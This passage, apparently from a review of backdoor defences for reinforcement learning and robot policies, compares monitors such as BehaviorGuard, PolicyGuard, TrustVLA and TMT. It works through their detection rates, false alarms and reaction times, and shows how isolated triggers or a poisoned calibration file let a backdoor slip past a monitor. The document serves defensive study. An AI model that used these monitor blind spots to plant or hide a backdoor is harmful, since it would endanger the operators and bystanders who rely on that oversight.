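summed over the actions. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, each with a mean probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A step with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.25, and one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 4.

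The score doesn't depend on the state, which can make it uninformative. If a policy always assigns probability 1 to one of two actions and chooses each half the time, both standard deviations are 0.5 and every step scores exactly 1, whether or not the action is sensible.

BehaviorGuard first uses these scores to check whether a policy has a backdoor. It combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs, and flags the policy if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs. Yu and colleagues report that this can work without the trigger, because a reliable backdoor also distorts the policy's ordinary action probabilities. Backdoored policies had more widely spread drift scores than clean ones in Breakout, but more concentrated scores in Sumo.

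Detecting this distortion seems to require a clean policy for comparison, but the paper assumes that the defender has only the suspect one. If the developer calibrates the detector on the suspect policy's runs, the distortion becomes part of the baseline.

The area under the detection curve (AUC) was above 0.90 in all four Atari games. An AUC of 1 means a detector separates two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Detection in competitive games also required a measure of how abruptly the drift changes, which raised the detection rate from 45–52% to 88–92% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

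BehaviorGuard marks each step whose drift exceeds the 95th percentile for clean episodes. After five marked steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action half the time, for as long as the drift continues. The substitute is the action the policy took most often at the same step number in clean episodes.

The table compares BehaviorGuard with projection and with BIRD and SHINE, which recover the trigger and retrain the policy. It gives average returns for the first four games and winning percentages for the other tasks. Each result without the trigger is followed by the result with it.

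| Task | No defence | Projection | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445, then 33 | 212, then 221 | 478, then 404 | 506, then 571 | 465, then 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722, then 114 | 282, then 429 | 626, then 653 | 880, then 952 | 775, then 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663, then 141 | 902, then 825 | 1,684, then 1,631 | not tested | 1,673, then 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9, then 2.1 | not tested | not tested | 18.2, then 17.9 | 18.5, then 18.2 |
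| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7, then 18.3 | not tested | 44.1, then 43.6 | 48.4, then 47.2 | 51.0, then 47.8 |
| Sumo | 33.0, then 15.9 | not tested | 31.3, then 29.3 | 37.2, then 35.8 | 33.3, then 36.6 |
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 49.9, then 18.8 | not tested | 44.4, then 42.4 | 50.8, then 45.2 | 49.4, then 49.7 |
| QMIX (cooperative) | 99.1, then 21.9 | not tested | 93.5, then 95.1 | 98.7, then 98.6 | 98.5, then 96.9 |
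| COMA (cooperative) | 95.1, then 35.7 | not tested | 91.2, then 93.6 | 95.8, then 88.1 | 95.3, then 94.2 |

BehaviorGuard restored performance in every task without retraining, and did better than ordinary PPO retraining. These results are surprisingly good for such a crude substitution. In Breakout, the ball could be anywhere at step 300, so the usual action for that step is often wrong, and the agent still takes half of the backdoored policy's actions. Yet BehaviorGuard's return with the trigger present was higher than the undefended policy's return without the trigger. Other researchers should reproduce this before anyone relies on it.

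The table shows that in competitive games, where the trigger is a sequence of opponent moves, SHINE recovered all of the lost performance in Sumo, 95% in You Shall Not Pass and 85% in Run to Goal. It did clearly worse than BehaviorGuard only in Run to Goal. These results only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that SHINE handles spatial triggers well, such as a patch on the screen, but struggles with sequences of opponent moves.

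A separate test gives better evidence. When the trigger was a patch that appeared in the four corners of the screen one after another, SHINE recovered 88% of the loss and BehaviorGuard 98%. When the trigger was a sequence of moves in a cooperative game, they recovered 84% and 95%. SHINE's weakest result, 72%, was against an attack that limits how much it changes the rewards.

### Uncertainty about single steps

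*PolicyGuard* needs only the policy's observations and actions, not its weights or action probabilities. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty, called the variance. The variance is low near examples the model has learned from and high far from them. In the simplest case, with one example at distance d and no noise, it is

1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

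where ℓ sets how far the example's influence reaches. The variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1ℓ, 0.63 at ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ.

The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the suspect policy for 20,000 episodes in a clean environment.
2. Train a recurrent network, which summarises the history of states and actions at each step, together with a Gaussian process that predicts the episode's final reward from these summaries.
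3. After deployment, join the history so far to the endings of many clean episodes, because the model needs complete episodes and the real ending hasn't happened yet.
4. Calculate the variance at the current step for each combination, average the middle half of the results, and flag the step if the average is too high.

The researchers tested this on three Atari games, where the trigger was a small patch, and on four competitive games between simulated robots, where it was a sequence of opponent moves. The average AUC was 0.856 for the Atari games and 0.859 for the robot games. STRIP, a defence adapted from image classification, did better on Atari, at 0.900, but it needs the action probabilities. SHINE, which has to wait for the whole episode, scored 0.819 on Atari and 0.796 on the robot games.

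PolicyGuard instead outperformed STRIP when the backdoor was a separate program that took control whenever the trigger appeared. On Atari, PolicyGuard's AUC was 0.868, while STRIP did no better than chance.

The paper presents a theorem that triggered steps have higher expected variance than clean ones. However, the theorem assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the model's reference points, and whether they do is most of what a developer would want to know. The proof also has a gap, because a step can be farther from every reference point and still have lower variance if the points' influences overlap.

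PolicyGuard only detects suspicious steps and leaves the response to the developer.

### Robot models trained by imitation

Two recent monitors are closer to the offline setting because they protect vision-language-action models trained on fixed sets of demonstrations. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how uncertainty varies across the image and through the network's layers. If the pattern leaves its normal range, the monitor looks for a small image region that restores the pattern when covered. If it finds one, it paints over that region before the model chooses an action. Otherwise, it enters a fail-safe mode.

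Against the BadVLA backdoor, the repair raised average success with the trigger from 0% to 90.2%, while success without the trigger stayed at about 97%. The repair works only for compact visual triggers because the region can cover at most about 6% of the image.

*TMT* (2026) tests whether a monitor still works on unfamiliar tasks. The monitor checks how unusual the model's internal representation of its inputs is, and how that representation changes between two layers. The researchers fitted the monitor on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others. For three attacks, it detected 100%, 83.4% and 73.6% of triggered episodes, with false alarms in 0.57%, 8.57% and 0% of clean episodes, respectively.

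The monitor selects which layers to compare only after it has detected an attack on a familiar task, so the results don't show how well it would detect a first attack on an unfamiliar task.

### How often a monitor raises false alarms

If a monitor wrongly flags a fraction f of clean steps, an episode of N steps produces N · f false alarms on average. The table also gives the chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

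| False-positive rate per step | Average false alarms in 1,000 steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

PolicyGuard detected 75% of steps triggered by Q-Inception, a recent attack, in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps. A machine that stopped at every flagged step could hardly operate. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 576,000 steps in an eight-hour day, so limiting it to one false alarm a day would require a false-alarm rate below 0.0002%.

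Error rates for whole episodes can be misleading too. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, then with Vyas and colleagues' detection rate of 92% and false-alarm rate of 3%, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

BehaviorGuard reduces false alarms by waiting for five marked steps in a row. The threshold marks 5% of clean steps, so if these were independent, five in a row would occur about once in three million steps. But neighbouring steps are usually similar. If each marked step has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance of five in a row at a given point is

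0.05 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 2%

The detector would then flag the policy as suspicious for about 20 steps of a clean 1,000-step episode, so a developer has to measure false alarms over complete runs.

### How quickly the monitor has to react

The table gives Gong and colleagues' results for the average loss of return when a backdoor in an offline-trained policy is triggered for different numbers of steps. Each figure approximates the loss if a monitor restored normal behaviour after that many steps.

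| Task | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 44.2% | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 10.5% | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 26.0% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane | 22.4% | 26.0% | 47.4% |

Two of these published averages seem slightly wrong. Averaging the individual results gives about 52% for Hopper at 10 steps and 20% for Carla-Lane at five.

Stopping the backdoor after five steps would prevent most of the damage on Half-Cheetah but less than a third of it on Hopper. BehaviorGuard lets at least four harmful actions through and then replaces only half of the rest, so with a 20-step trigger, an average of 12 harmful actions would still take effect.

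Isolated triggers are even harder for BehaviorGuard. When Gong and colleagues showed the trigger at every tenth step, returns fell by 20% to 60% on average, depending on the task. BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five marked steps in a row, which would never occur here unless the drift continued after the trigger disappeared.

PolicyGuard can flag a single step. Its evaluation used only the first four steps after the trigger activated the backdoor. The researchers found that failure usually took at least seven malicious steps in Atari and ten in the robot games. Detection that early would leave time to intervene in those games, but a Hopper policy can lose much of its return sooner.

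### What the machine can do after an alarm

A human operator can judge unfamiliar situations but needs time to take over. At 20 actions a second, a two-second delay lasts 40 steps, twice as long as the longest trigger in the table above.

An automatic fallback controller reacts faster, but it must be able to recover from whatever position the backdoor leaves the machine in. It should also come from a different source, because a second policy trained on the same poisoned file may have the same backdoor. If the trigger is a set of false sensor readings, the fallback controller needs other sensors, or it will act on the same false readings.

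A safe stop suits a robot arm that can hold its position, but not a one-legged robot in mid-hop. A car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause an accident. A safe stop also lets an attacker halt the machine at will by showing the trigger.

Replacing single actions interrupts the task less, but the replacement has to suit the current state. BehaviorGuard chooses its substitutes using only the time step. A developer with a fast simulator could instead plan the next few steps, as Chen, Chin and colleagues do in Plan2Cleanse, but this takes much more computation.

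False alarms lower performance whichever response is used. Suppose the fallback controller gets half the normal reward and stays in control for 100 steps after each alarm. One false alarm per 1,000 steps would reduce the return by about 5%.

A genuine alarm also gives the developer a recording of the trigger, which earlier defences had to search for. *TMT* used triggered observations to repair robot models. It paired scenes with and without the trigger and trained a copy of the model to respond to both as the original did to the clean scene. Task success with the trigger rose to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and success without it changed by at most 2.2%. Creating the pairs requires a simulator or another way to reproduce each scene with and without the trigger.

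### Calibrating a monitor for an offline-trained policy

None of the three reinforcement learning detectors appears to have been tested on policies from offline reinforcement learning. Vyas and colleagues used a policy trained online. The BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard experiments used attacks on online training, plus BACKDOORL, which implants its backdoor by imitation learning.

These results may not carry over to offline-trained policies. Activation clustering mostly missed Gong and colleagues' velocity triggers, so Vyas and colleagues' detector might miss them too. BehaviorGuard's drift score is computed from a list of actions with probabilities, but a TD3+BC policy outputs a single set of continuous torques. PolicyGuard can handle continuous actions, but its calibration uses 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, or up to four million steps. Someone who trained offline because trials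 are expensive can't easily collect that many.

The obvious alternative is to calibrate the monitor on the training file but, as with projection, a poisoned file can hide the trigger. Suppose that 10% of the records contain the trigger and that all of them score higher than any clean record. If the developer sets the threshold to flag the top 2% of the file, the monitor will flag only

2% / 10% = 20%

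of triggered records. With a clean file and the same setting, it would have flagged all of them. The poisoned calibration would also eliminate false alarms on clean records, so the monitor would look better in an ordinary test.

The effect on PolicyGuard could be worse. The file contains many examples of the trigger together with the harmful action, so a Gaussian process fitted to it would give that combination a low variance.

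A smaller set of trusted records avoids this problem. The developer can feed the recorded observations to the policy and log its activations or action probabilities without running the machine. But these records may come from a slower or clumsier policy than the one being deployed, and a cheetah that runs faster than any in the records would then set off false alarms. The developer should therefore adjust the threshold during supervised runs where nobody else can present a trigger, before letting the monitor take control.
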